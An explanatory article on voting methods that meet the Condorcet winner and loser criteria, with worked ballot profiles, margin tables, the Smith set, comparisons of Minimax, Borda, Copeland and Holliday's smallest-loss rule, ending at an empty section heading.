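# Voting methods that satisfy both the Condorcet winner and Condorcet loser criteria, and what they give up

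## Ballots, head-to-head results and the two criteria

A voting method is a rule for choosing a winner from the ballots. When voters rank the candidates, their ballots show how any two would fare head-to-head. The Condorcet winner criterion requires a method to elect a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, whenever there is one. The Condorcet loser criterion forbids electing a candidate who loses to every rival head-to-head. Both are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, although Jean-Charles de Borda, a fellow member of the French Academy of Sciences, first raised the complaint behind the second.

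The method of electing the candidate with the most first-place votes fails both criteria. Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, and several other methods meet both. But every such method lacks something else that voters might reasonably want, such as a guarantee that nobody gets a worse result by voting, and some of these losses are provably unavoidable.

### From ballots to margins

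Voting theorists call the collection of all voters' rankings a profile. Borda used the profile below to make the complaint in *On elections by ballot*. It has 21 voters and three candidates, and each column is a group of voters with the same ranking.

| | 1 voter | 7 voters | 7 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | c | b |
| Third | c | b | a | a |

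Leaving c aside, the first two groups, 8 voters in all, rank a above b, and the other 13 voters rank b above a. The margin of b over a is the number of voters who rank b above a minus the number who rank a above b, which is 13 − 8 = 5. The margin of a over b is −5. Between a and c the count is again 8 to 13. Between b and c, 8 voters prefer b (the single voter in the first column and the 7 in the third), and the remaining 13 prefer c. The table shows all the results, with each entry giving the margin of the row candidate over the column candidate.

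| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | −5 | −5 |
| **b** | 5 | – | −5 |
| **c** | 5 | 5 | – |

A margin graph shows the same table as a drawing, with one dot per candidate and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each head-to-head contest, labeled with the margin. Here the arrows go from c to a, from c to b and from b to a, each labeled 5.

Candidate c has a positive margin over every other candidate, so c is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a is the Condorcet loser because every other candidate has a positive margin over a. The ordinary method counts only first places, of which candidate a has 8, b has 7 and c has 6. It therefore elects the Condorcet loser and puts the Condorcet winner last.

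Real voters often rank only a few candidates. The usual convention treats the rest as tied at the bottom, and a voter who ties two candidates adds nothing to the margin between them. With such ties, which of two victories is larger can depend on how one measures them. If 51 voters prefer x to y and 49 prefer y to x, the margin is 2. If 50 prefer x to y and the other 50 have no preference, the margin is 50. Some authors instead count only the votes on the winning side, which makes the first victory larger (51 against 50). When every voter ranks every candidate without ties, the two measures put victories in the same order.

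### The two criteria, stated exactly

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, gives the definitions in a form that leaves no room for argument. A voting method F assigns to each profile P a non-empty set F(P) of winners, drawn from the candidates in P. Then:

- F satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion if, for every profile P and candidate x, whenever the margin of x over y is positive for every other candidate y, F(P) = {x}.
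- F satisfies the Condorcet loser criterion if, for every profile P with more than one candidate and every candidate x in it, whenever the margin of y over x is positive for every other candidate y, x is not in F(P).

A method that meets the Condorcet winner criterion is called a Condorcet method. The Condorcet winner has to win alone, so a method that declares a tie between them and another candidate fails. A Condorcet loser may not win, even as part of a tie. A Condorcet winner must beat every rival, and a Condorcet loser must lose to every rival, with no draws. If a candidate beats all rivals but one and draws with that one, there is no Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet winner criterion doesn't restrict who wins.

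A voting method can meet one criterion and fail the other. Borda's points method meets the loser criterion but fails the winner criterion. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest, does the reverse.

### Where the criteria came from

The Academy of Sciences elected its own members, and Barnett's *The French Connection* reports that it had set up commissions on how to reach a majority in those elections as early as 1699. Borda argued against the ordinary method before the Academy in June 1770, and his memoir was printed in 1784. He attributed the result of the 21-voter election to what is now called vote splitting. Thirteen voters agree that a is the worst candidate, but they divide their first places between b and c, so a wins. Borda compared b and c to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

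Borda's remedy was to give equally spaced points for every position on the ballot. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, the 21 voters give c 26 points, b 21 and a 16. Borda noticed that these totals are also the number of votes each candidate collects across all the head-to-head contests. For example, a gets 8 against b and 8 against c, which makes 16. The method can therefore never elect a Condorcet loser, because such a candidate takes less than half the votes in every contest and so has a below-average total, which means someone else has a higher one. Among methods that give points for positions, only the Borda count guarantees this. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, credit the result to Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein, who published it in 1976.

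By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, but not always the highest one, and this was Condorcet's objection. Condorcet, who helped to organise the Academy's elections as its permanent secretary, published an essay on voting in 1785. It praised the method of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" for its simplicity, then gave an example with 81 voters in which the method goes wrong. In Barnett's account of the example, 30 voters rank the candidates abc (a first, then b, then c), 1 ranks them acb, 10 cab, 29 bac, 10 bca and 1 cba. Candidate a beats b by 41 votes to 40 and c by 60 to 21, so a is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda totals are 109 for b, 101 for a and 33 for c. Different point values would not put a ahead of b, because each comes last on 11 ballots and b has 39 first places to a's 31.

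A supporter of the Borda count could defend its choice of b by arguing that b has wider support, since b beats c by 69 to 12, a better result than a's against c, and loses to a by only one vote. A supporter of Condorcet could reply that the choice is between a and b, and a majority prefers a. If c, who has no chance, withdrew, a would win under any sensible method. Adopting the winner criterion means siding with Condorcet here, even when the majority is tiny and the minority may care much more about the result.

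### The usual reasons for wanting them

The most common modern defence of both criteria is the argument from withdrawal. Holliday argues that a candidate who would win every two-candidate race should also win the full election, because otherwise the result depends on which losing candidates stayed in. Likewise, a candidate who would lose every two-candidate race should lose the full election. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *Stable Voting*, note that a Condorcet winner, by definition, cannot be dislodged by a new candidate whom the Condorcet winner beats. Their example is the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where Al Gore would plausibly have beaten both George W. Bush and Ralph Nader head-to-head, though this is partly conjecture because voters did not rank the candidates. Bush won the state with Nader in the race.

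The loser criterion also has a simpler justification. If a Condorcet loser takes office, a majority of voters would have preferred any other candidate in a head-to-head vote. That majority may differ from rival to rival, though, and each may be slim. A candidate who loses every contest by one vote can look less objectionable than one who wins most of them and loses one by a landslide. Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser, and Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four*, concedes in its defense that keeping losses small may matter more than winning contests. Anyone who agrees has a reason not to insist on the loser criterion.

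### Cycles and the Smith set

Three voters are enough to produce an election with no Condorcet winner. If their ballots are abc, bca and cab, two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser. Adding a fourth candidate d at the bottom of all three ballots makes d a Condorcet loser, but there is still no Condorcet winner.

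Cycles are uncommon in real elections but do occur. Holliday and Pacuit found one in the ballots for the Govan ward of Glasgow City Council in 2007, where eleven candidates stood. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Each of the three beat all eight other candidates.

Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter make up the Smith set of that election, which is the smallest non-empty group of candidates each of whom beats everyone outside the group. There can be only one smallest group. If two groups had this property and neither contained the other, a candidate found only in the first would have to both beat and lose to a candidate found only in the second, which is impossible. So one of any two such groups always contains the other, and the smallest lies inside all the rest. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains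 only that candidate. A Condorcet loser is never in the Smith set, because the other candidates all beat the loser and so form a group with the property.

Finding it by hand takes a few lines:

1. Count each candidate's head-to-head wins, with half a win for a draw.
2. Start the group with whoever has the most.
3. Add every candidate whom some member of the group fails to beat.
4. Repeat step 3 until nobody is left to add.

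Step 2 is safe because members of the Smith set beat everyone outside it, so they always have more wins than any outsider. Step 3 adds only candidates who must be in the set.

In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) describe the Smith set as the candidates one can defend against complaints. Suppose x wins and somebody objects that a majority prefers y to x. If x is in the Smith set, one can answer with a chain of head-to-head wins from x to y, in which x beats one candidate, who beats another, and so on until one of them beats y. No such chain leads from a candidate outside the Smith set to any member of it.

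### Why a method may return several winners

The three-voter cycle also shows why the definitions refer to a set of winners. Every candidate there is in the same position, with one win and one loss, each by a single vote, so a method that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must return all three. Döring and colleagues use the simplest case, two candidates with equal votes, to point out that a method which always names exactly one winner has to break the symmetry somewhere, by lot or by some fixed order of the candidates. Exact ties like these are rare in a large electorate, but some methods produce ties of their own, returning several winners even when no two margins are equal.

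### A four-candidate cycle

With three candidates and no draws, most Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the smallest loss. Holliday (2025) notes that these methods can disagree when there are four candidates. The following election is a convenient test case because well-known Condorcet methods elect different candidates.

| | over a | over b | over c | over d |
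|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 3 | 7 | −11 |
| **b** | −3 | – | 9 | 1 |
| **c** | −7 | −9 | – | 5 |
| **d** | 11 | −1 | −5 | – |

From largest margin to smallest, d beats a by 11, b beats c by 9, a beats c by 7, c beats d by 5, a beats b by 3, and b beats d by 1. Every candidate wins at least one contest and loses at least one, so there is no Condorcet winner or Condorcet loser. The Smith set includes a and b, which have the most wins with two each. It also includes d, because a does not beat d, and c, because d does not beat c, so it contains all four candidates. The six margins are all different, so no method has to decide between two victories of the same size.

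These 23 ballots produce the table:

| Voters | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | cdab | abcd | bdac | dbac | bcda |

Debord's 1987 theorem guarantees that any table of margins in which all the numbers are odd, or all are even, comes from some set of ballots that rank every candidate without ties, so we know that ballots like these exist without constructing them. The margins must be all odd or all even because if k of n voters prefer x to y, the margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd exactly when n is odd.

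Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, set out the construction for even margins. Adding the ballots dabc and cbda raises the margin of d over a by 2 and leaves every other margin unchanged, because both ballots put d above a and they order every other pair in opposite ways. Pairs like this can build any table of even margins. A table of odd margins can be built by starting from a single ballot, which makes every margin 1 or −1, and correcting it with pairs.

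Starting from abcd, this recipe produces the four-candidate table with 33 ballots. The 23 ballots above produce the same table, and 23 is the minimum. The margins of d over a, a over c and c over d add up to 23. These three results form a cycle, so each ballot can agree with at most two of them and adds at most 1 to the sum.

A margin-based method, one whose winners depend only on the margins, chooses the same winners from the 33 ballots as from the 23. A method that uses first places can choose different winners. Ding and colleagues give the example of instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and whose winner the margins do not determine. Candidate d has the fewest first places in the 23 ballots, with 4, and the most in the 33, with 14.

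## How to test whether a method meets both criteria

Plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places, fails both criteria in Borda's 21-voter election. One such election is enough to show that a method fails, but showing that it passes requires an argument that covers every possible election. For these two criteria, the arguments are short.

### Methods that meet only the loser criterion

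Instant runoff never elects a Condorcet loser, because the winner must beat the other finalist head-to-head and a Condorcet loser loses every such contest. But it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the 21-voter election, the Condorcet winner, c, has the fewest first places and is eliminated first. All 6 of c's voters rank b second, so b then beats a by 13 to 8. Something similar happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. As Darlington (2018) recounts in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, instant runoff eliminated the Democrat, who beat each of the five other candidates head-to-head, and the voters soon abandoned the method.

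How a method handles ties can affect whether it meets the criteria. *Avoiding Social Disappointment in Elections* (Javidian, Jamshidi and Ramezanian, 2018) uses a version of instant runoff that eliminates all candidates tied for the fewest first places at once, and this version fails the Condorcet loser criterion. In one of the paper's examples, 4 voters rank abc, 3 rank cba and 3 rank bca. Candidates b and c tie with 3 first places each, so both are eliminated and a wins, despite losing to each of them 4 to 6. If only one of the two is eliminated, the other beats a.

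Two-round elections have a similar weakness. They pass the loser criterion if a first-round win requires more than half of the votes, because any other winner must win a head-to-head runoff. Felsenthal's *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (2010) lists the method as passing but gives 40 percent as a usual first-round threshold, and with that threshold it fails. Suppose 3 voters rank abc, 2 rank bca and 2 rank cba. Candidate a wins in the first round with 43 percent, although 4 of the 7 voters rank a last.

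Methods based on grades can fail both criteria with only two candidates. In Felsenthal's example, five voters grade x and y from 1 to 10 and the higher average wins. Candidate x gets 2, 2, 2, 3 and 10, an average of 3.8. Candidate y gets 1, 1, 1, 10 and 7, an average of 4.0, and wins, although four of the five voters graded x higher.

### Why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser

Rewriting Borda totals as sums of margins gives a proof that also covers ballots with ties, as long as tied candidates share their points equally. Add up a candidate's margins over every rival:

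s(x) = the sum of Margin(x, y) over all other candidates y.

With n voters, x gets (n + Margin(x, y))/2 votes against y. With m candidates, these votes add up to a Borda total of (n(m − 1) + s(x))/2, where s(x) is the sum of x's margins against the other candidates. Only s(x) differs between candidates, so the Borda winner is the candidate with the highest s(x).

The values of s(x) for all candidates add up to zero, because each contest between x and y contributes the margin of x over y and the margin of y over x, which cancel. A Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every rival, so its s is negative. Some other candidate must then have a positive s, so the Condorcet loser cannot come first.

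For a Condorcet winner, the same reasoning shows that s is positive but not that it is the highest. The Borda count can therefore miss the Condorcet winner, as it does in Condorcet's 81-voter example.

### Three candidates are too few to separate the criteria

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no losses and every other candidate has at least one, so Minimax always elects the Condorcet winner alone. In other elections it can elect a Condorcet loser, but not when there are only three candidates.

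Suppose c is the Condorcet loser among a, b and c, and no contest is a draw. Then a and b both beat c, and one of them also beats the other, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Any method that meets the winner criterion must elect that candidate alone, so it cannot elect c.

This argument fails if a and b draw. Suppose that of 10 voters, 3 rank abc, 3 rank bac, 2 rank cab and 2 rank cba. Candidates a and b draw 5 to 5, and each beats c by 6 to 4, so there is no Condorcet winner and c is the Condorcet loser. A method that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the most first places, would elect c, who has 4 to 3 each for a and b. Minimax elects both a and b, since neither loses to another candidate.

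Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method (also known as Beat Path) meet both criteria but Minimax does not, so methods that usually give the same results can still differ on the criteria. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, point out that with three candidates, several well-known methods, including Ranked Pairs and Schulze, coincide with Minimax or differ only in breaking its ties. The results are usually the same with more candidates too. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, cites simulations in which that method agreed with Minimax in almost 99 percent of cases.

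The difference can appear once there are four candidates. A Condorcet loser then has three rivals, who can beat one another in a cycle. If they do, there is no Condorcet winner, so the winner criterion doesn't restrict who wins.

### Fifteen voters who elect a Condorcet loser

| Voters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | dabc | dbca | dcab | abcd | bcad | cabd |

Candidate d is first on 6 ballots and last on the other 9, so it loses to each rival by 3 votes. Of the 15 voters, 5 rank the other candidates abc, 5 rank them bca and 5 rank them cab. Ten voters therefore prefer a to b, ten prefer b to c, and ten prefer c to a.

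| | over a | over b | over c | over d | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 5 | −5 | 3 | 5 |
| **b** | −5 | – | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **c** | 5 | −5 | – | 3 | 5 |
| **d** | −3 | −3 | −3 | – | 3 |

Minimax elects d, whose worst loss is the smallest. The Borda count ranks d last, since s(d) = −9 and each of the others has s = 3.

The economist Peyton Young published another rule in 1977 with the same flaw. For each candidate, it finds the smallest number of voters whose removal would make that candidate the Condorcet winner, and it elects the candidate with the lowest number. If 4 of the 9 voters who rank d last leave, d beats every rival by 6 to 5. Candidate a loses to c by 5 to 10, so at least 6 voters have to leave before a can beat c. The same is true of b and c against the rivals that beat them, so Young's rule elects d. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*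 (2022) describes a variant that requires only that the candidate not lose to any rival. It also elects d, who needs 3 removals, while each of the others needs 5.

Dodgson's rule is a third method of this kind. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates on voters' ballots to become the Condorcet winner. With these 15 voters, it returns a tie between a, b and c. Candidate d needs two more votes against each of three rivals to reach a majority of 8, and each swap changes only one vote in one contest, so d needs 6 swaps. Candidate a needs only three more votes, all against c, and three swaps provide them because c is directly above a on all ten ballots that rank c higher.

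If the 2 and 3 voters in each group become 6 and 7, however, Dodgson's rule fails the Condorcet loser criterion. With 39 voters, candidate d loses to each rival by 18 to 21 and still needs two more votes in each contest, or 6 swaps in total. Candidate a now loses to c by 13 to 26 and needs 7 more votes to reach 20, and b and c are in the same position. Dodgson's rule therefore elects d, at 6 swaps against 7. Brandt's *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* gives a smaller example from Hannu Nurmi with 29 voters, in which 10 rank dabc, 8 rank bcad, 7 rank cabd and 4 rank dcab. Candidate d loses every contest by 14 to 15 and needs 3 swaps, while the next closest candidate, c, needs 4.

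The rule is named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), but he did not propose it as an election method. Brandt notes that Dodgson, in the pamphlet where he began counting such swaps, concluded that there should be no election if a cycle persists.

All three methods elect the candidate who is closest to being a Condorcet winner, but they measure closeness differently. Young's rule counts voters removed, and Dodgson's counts swaps. Minimax counts voters added, since Holliday and Pacuit observe that its winners are the candidates who could become Condorcet winner with the fewest new voters. In the 15-voter election, d needs 4 new supporters and each of the others needs 6. But a Condorcet loser who loses every contest narrowly is also close to winning them all, so electing the closest candidate does not guarantee that a method meets the loser criterion.

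The Borda count can also be described in terms of closeness. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become every voter's first choice, as Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko recall in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*. In the 39-voter election, d needs 63 swaps, 3 on each of 21 ballots, and each of the other candidates needs 57. By this measure d is the farthest from winning, even though both rules count the same kind of swap.

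### The case for electing d anyway

The psychologist Richard Darlington defends Minimax because it elects candidates like d. *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016) describes a village choosing between three sites for a park. Candidates A, B and C each favor a different site, and D wants to study the question further. The 605 voters use the same six rankings as the 15 voters above, with 100 voters ranking DCAB and 101 choosing each of the other five. D loses to each rival by one vote, while each of the others has a loss of more than 200. If one voter moved D from last place to first, D would become the Condorcet winner, whereas any other candidate would need more than 100 such changes. Darlington concludes that D is the obvious winner.

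Darlington made this a separate criterion in his 2018 paper. Suppose one candidate is the Condorcet winner, or would be if a single voter moved that candidate to the top, and every rival would need at least k such changes to become the Condorcet winner. A method fails the criterion if it can reject that candidate no matter how large k is. In the village election, adding the same number of voters to each of the six groups can make k arbitrarily large, while D remains one vote away from being the Condorcet winner. The criterion therefore conflicts with the loser criterion, which Darlington gives up.

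Young gives a second argument, calling the Minimax winner the candidate "most stable against overthrow", as Holliday (2024) reports in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*. If the voters who prefer a to d in the 15-voter election insisted on replacing d with a, their margin would be 3. The voters who prefer c to a could then insist on replacing a with c, with a margin of 5. Any reason for removing d is therefore a stronger reason for removing a.

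Darlington also tries to show that a Condorcet loser can be the best choice. He takes an 11-voter example that Felsenthal uses against Minimax, in which D loses every contest by one vote, and gives each voter and candidate a position on three policy dimensions that would produce exactly those rankings. D's average distance from the voters is 42, and the other candidates' averages are between 77 and 82. This proves that it can happen, but Darlington chose the positions. He put D's five supporters almost exactly where D is and the other six voters at least 64 units away from D. Rankings do not show how far apart people are, so an election officer cannot tell from the ballots alone whether an election is of this kind.

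Darlington's statistical argument is more general. He treats the 605 voters as a random sample of a larger population and asks how well the ballots fit the hypothesis that a given candidate is that population's Condorcet winner. On a scale from 0 to 1, D scores 0.9992, and every other candidate scores below 1 in 600 trillion. But the ballots perfectly fit the hypothesis that D is the population's Condorcet loser, because D is the Condorcet loser among the 605. D is therefore the best choice for finding the population's Condorcet winner, with roughly an even chance of being one, but any other candidate is a better choice for avoiding its Condorcet loser.

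Opponents of Minimax can point out that in these elections the same 9 of 15 voters prefer every other candidate to d. Felsenthal thinks a method that can elect someone whom a majority ranks last should be disqualified, however rarely this happens. Minimax also violates reversal symmetry. If all 15 voters reversed their ballots, d would be the Condorcet winner, and Minimax would elect d again. Schulze cites Donald Saari's objection that such a method identifies the same candidate as both the best and the worst.

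Darlington's village shows an awkward consequence of insisting on both criteria, since one voter's change of mind turns D from a candidate who must not win into one who must. But a majority vote between two candidates has the same property whenever the result is close, and few people think that is a reason to elect the candidate with 302 votes over the one with 303. Minimax also has the advantage that extra first-place support never makes its winner lose, which matters more to some of its supporters than the loser criterion.

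### Two ways to prove that a method passes

The quickest test is to check whether the method always elects a member of the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. A method that does so meets both criteria, because the Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and never contains a Condorcet loser.

Copeland's method, for example, elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, counting a draw as half. Members of the Smith set always have more wins than outsiders, so the method meets both criteria.

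Eliminating everyone outside the Smith set before applying a method therefore makes any method meet both criteria. In the 15-voter election, the Smith set is a, b and c, so this step eliminates d, and Minimax then returns a tie between the other three. Brandt mentions that some authors interpret Dodgson's rule as including this step, based on a comment in Dodgson's pamphlet, and that version meets both criteria.

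Brandt also quotes Peter Fishburn, who found it hard to imagine an objection to the Smith set requirement that would not count equally against electing Condorcet winners. Darlington's village example seems to provide such an objection. Darlington insists on electing a Condorcet winner if there is one. He would elect D because one more vote would have made D the Condorcet winner, and that reason applies only when there is no Condorcet winner.

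The other way to pass is to combine two rules. **A method meets both criteria if it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise uses a rule that never elects a Condorcet loser.** A Condorcet winner cannot also be the Condorcet loser, and when there is no Condorcet winner, the fallback rule excludes the loser. Black's method falls back on the Borda count, and Condorcet-IRV falls back on instant runoff.

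The condition on the fallback matters because with plurality as the fallback, d again wins the 15-voter election, with 6 first places against 3 for each of the others. A method can meet both criteria without always electing from the Smith set. Felsenthal reproduces Fishburn's election with five voters and eight candidates, in which Black's method elects a candidate outside that set.

### Which methods pass

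The table combines these arguments with results from Felsenthal, who compared 17 methods, and from Holliday, who covers several newer ones.

| Method | Condorcet winner criterion | Condorcet loser criterion | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fail | Fail | Borda's 21 voters |
| Average grade (range voting) | Fail | Fail | Two candidates, five voters |
| Two rounds, majority needed to win the first | Fail | Pass | Last round is head-to-head |
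| Instant runoff | Fail | Pass | Last round is head-to-head |
| Borda count | Fail | Pass | Margins add up to zero |
| Minimax | Pass | Fail | 15 voters |
| Young's rule | Pass | Fail | 15 voters |
| Dodgson's rule | Pass | Fail | 29 voters |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise plurality | Pass | Fail | 15 voters |
| Black's method, Condorcet-IRV | Pass | Pass | Safe fallback rule |
| Copeland, Nanson, Kemeny | Pass | Pass | Elect from the Smith set |
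| Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Stable Voting | Pass | Pass | Elect from the Smith set |

Published tables of this kind can look contradictory because authors use the same name for different methods. Felsenthal lists Minimax as "Condorcet's procedure", following Duncan Black's suggestion about what Condorcet had in mind, so "Condorcet" fails the loser criterion there. Javidian and colleagues use "Condorcet's method" to mean electing every candidate whom nobody beats, which can leave an election without a winner, and they list it as passing. Their table also lists instant runoff as failing, because of the way they eliminate tied candidates.

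### What a method can still do after passing

A method that meets both criteria can elect a candidate even though every voter prefers one particular rival. Suppose a committee votes on two candidates at a time and keeps the winner of each vote for the next. A Condorcet winner survives every vote and a Condorcet loser cannot win the last one, so this procedure meets both criteria. Let three voters rank four candidates abcd, bcda and cdab. Candidate a beats b, b beats c, and d beats a, each by 2 to 1. If the committee starts with b against c, then puts the winner against a and the winner of that vote against d, it elects d, even though all three voters prefer c to d.

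A method that meets both criteria can also elect a candidate whom many voters like least. Someone whom 51 percent of voters rank first and 49 percent rank last is the Condorcet winner, so every method that meets the winner criterion has to elect them. Javidian and colleagues defined *social disappointment* as an election with three or more candidates in which the winner is last on at least half of the ballots. They proved that no method for four or more candidates can both avoid social disappointment and meet the winner criterion.

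Their version of the Condorcet criterion is broader than the usual one, and the proof depends on the difference. It counts a draw as good as a win, so it also covers a candidate who draws with everyone. The smallest election in their proof has one voter for each of the six rankings in the 15-voter example. Candidate d is first on three ballots and last on three, and draws 3 to 3 with everyone. The others beat one another in a cycle, by 4 to 2 each time. Candidate d is the only unbeaten candidate, so by their criterion d must win, although half the voters rank d last. With three candidates, a candidate who draws with everyone cannot be the only one unbeaten, because whichever of the other two wins or draws the contest between them is also unbeaten.

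Under the strict definition, which requires a Condorcet winner to beat every rival, the conflict disappears. A candidate who is last on half of the ballots gets at most half of the votes against anyone, and so cannot be a Condorcet winner. A candidate who is last on more than half of the ballots is a Condorcet loser, so a method that meets the loser criterion can produce social disappointment only when a winner is last on exactly half, which requires an even number of voters. Some methods that meet both criteria do produce it in that case. Copeland's method gives all four candidates in the six-voter election 1.5 points, so d is among the winners.

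One method that meets both criteria elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it strikes out every candidate who is last on at least half of the ballots and uses the Borda count on the rest. At most two candidates can be last on at least half of the ballots, so with three or more candidates, at least one remains. If two or more remain, a Condorcet loser among them also loses to each of the others, so the Borda count will not elect that candidate. If only one remains, there were three candidates, and the two struck out were each last on exactly half of the ballots. The remaining candidate was therefore ahead of each of them on at least half of the ballots and is not a Condorcet loser.

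## Simple methods that add a fallback to the head-to-head check

Methods that meet both criteria elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they differ only in what they do when there is none. Several have a fallback that takes a sentence or two to explain.

### Most head-to-head wins

Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. It is named after A. H. Copeland, who described it in seminar notes in 1951, but the idea is much older. Equal Vote, an American group that campaigns for new voting methods, promotes it to voters as "Ranked Robin" and dates it to 1299 on its page of that name. The winner is also the candidate who would need the fewest head-to-head results reversed to become the Condorcet winner.

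The trouble with Copeland's method is that it often ties. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate has one win. With four candidates and no draws, there are six contests and therefore six wins. If there is no Condorcet winner, nobody has more than two wins, so at least two candidates must have two each to reach that total, and the method always ties. In the four-candidate cycle from the first section, a beats b and c, and b beats c and d, so a and b tie with two wins each, while c and d have one each.

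With five or more candidates, one candidate can win more head-to-head contests than any other without beating everyone, so a cycle no longer guarantees a tie. Adding voters does little to prevent ties, because Copeland's method ignores the size of each win. Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle* (2020) reports simulations in which every ranking was equally likely, and the share of elections with more than one Copeland winner hardly changed with the number of voters or candidates. The number of candidates presumably made little difference because cycles become more common as ties within them become rarer.

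Sports leagues separate teams with equal records by point difference, and the same method can break these ties. Foley (2021) proposed it for American primaries in *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries*. The candidates with the best win-loss records would advance to a two-person general election, with ties broken by the total votes for and against each candidate in all head-to-head contests. Those totals are Borda scores. In the four-candidate cycle, b's margins add up to 7 and a's to −1, so b finishes ahead.

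### Breaking the ties by the smallest loss

Holliday's simpler proposal elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If several tie, it elects the one among them with the smallest head-to-head loss. In the four-candidate cycle, a's only loss is to d by 11 and b's only loss is to a by 3, so b wins.

Holliday designed the rule for "Final Four" elections like Alaska's, in which voters rank four candidates who advanced from an earlier round. (Alaska counts those ballots by instant runoff.) In *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), Holliday argues that clubs and professional associations can use a sophisticated method, but that simplicity is essential in public elections, where Condorcet methods have a reputation for being impossible to explain. With four candidates, there are only six head-to-head contests. If every candidate lost at least two, there would be at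 least eight losses, so someone must have at most one. Everyone tied for the most wins therefore also has at most one loss, and the rule doesn't need to specify which loss to consider.

With five candidates, there is one extremely improbable kind of election in which every candidate has two wins and two losses. Suppose A loses by 6 and by 2, B loses twice by 4, and everyone else loses by more. Holliday's first idea was to compare worst losses, which elects B. The 2025 paper compares smallest losses, which elects A, on the grounds that A is nearest to having more wins than anyone else. Changing A's margin by 3 would turn the smaller loss into a win. This rule can also be explained to voters without the phrase "the candidate whose worst loss is smallest". Its drawback is that A's other loss no longer matters, so A would still win after losing that matchup by 6,000.

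A natural alternative first compares how the tied candidates did against each other. In the four-candidate cycle, this variant elects a, who beat b. Holliday rejects it because b is closer to being the Condorcet winner. If b did 4 better against a, b would beat everyone, but a would still lose to d even after doing 4 better in every contest.

### The axioms behind the smallest-loss rule

That last comparison is one of five axioms from which Holliday derives the rule. They apply to margin-based methods:

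- **Proximity to Condorcet.** Suppose that adding n to one of x's margins would make x the Condorcet winner, and that adding n to every one of y's margins would not make y the Condorcet winner. Then y cannot be the only winner.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Defeats.** If x is the only winner, changing a margin that involves neither x nor y cannot make y the only winner.
- **Win Monotonicity.** If x is the only winner, x remains so when one of x's victories and one of y's victories over some third candidate grow by the same amount.
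- **Win Dominance.** If x beats y, and also beats everyone whom y beats by at least as much as y does, then y cannot be the only winner.
- **Rare Ties.** If no two margins are equal, there is only one winner.

Holliday proves that with up to four candidates and no two margins equal, a method that satisfies all five must agree with the smallest-loss rule. The four-candidate cycle shows how the proof works. Rare Ties requires a single winner, and Proximity to Condorcet rules out a, as above, which leaves b, c and d.

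Suppose d were the winner. Add 20 to d's victory over a, making it 31, and 20 to b's victory over c, making it 29. By Win Monotonicity, d still wins. Now reverse the contest between a and c so that c wins it by 41. The only candidate d beats is a, and c beats both d and a, the latter by more than d does, so Win Dominance rules out d. Candidates a and c now have losses of at least 29, while b's only loss is by 3, so Proximity to Condorcet rules out a and c, and b must win. But this last step changed only the contest between a and c, which by Independence of Irrelevant Defeats cannot change the winner from d to b. So d was not the original winner. A similar argument rules out c, which leaves b.

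Holliday admits that Win Dominance is the least compelling of the five axioms, but the result depends on it, because Minimax satisfies the other four. Win Dominance excludes Condorcet losers, because they lose to every other candidate and beat nobody. It also excludes some candidates with small losses, which a supporter of Minimax would object to. Copeland's method satisfies every axiom except Rare Ties.

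For five candidates, Holliday replaces the first axiom with a version about having the most wins outright, and adds Immunity to Spoilers, under which a newcomer who loses head-to-head to the previous winner cannot make a third candidate win. As Holliday says, the new version of the first axiom assumes that a candidate with more wins than anyone else should be elected. Anyone who doubts that a win by one vote should count as much as a win by a thousand will not accept that axiom.

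The four-candidate cycle gives some reason for doubt. Candidate b beats d by one vote. If one of the five voters who rank the candidates bdac moved d above b, d would have two wins, tied with a, and b would have one. The smallest-loss rule would then elect d, because d loses to c by 5 while a loses to d by 11. Minimax would still elect b, whose worst loss would remain 3.

### Minimax inside the Smith set

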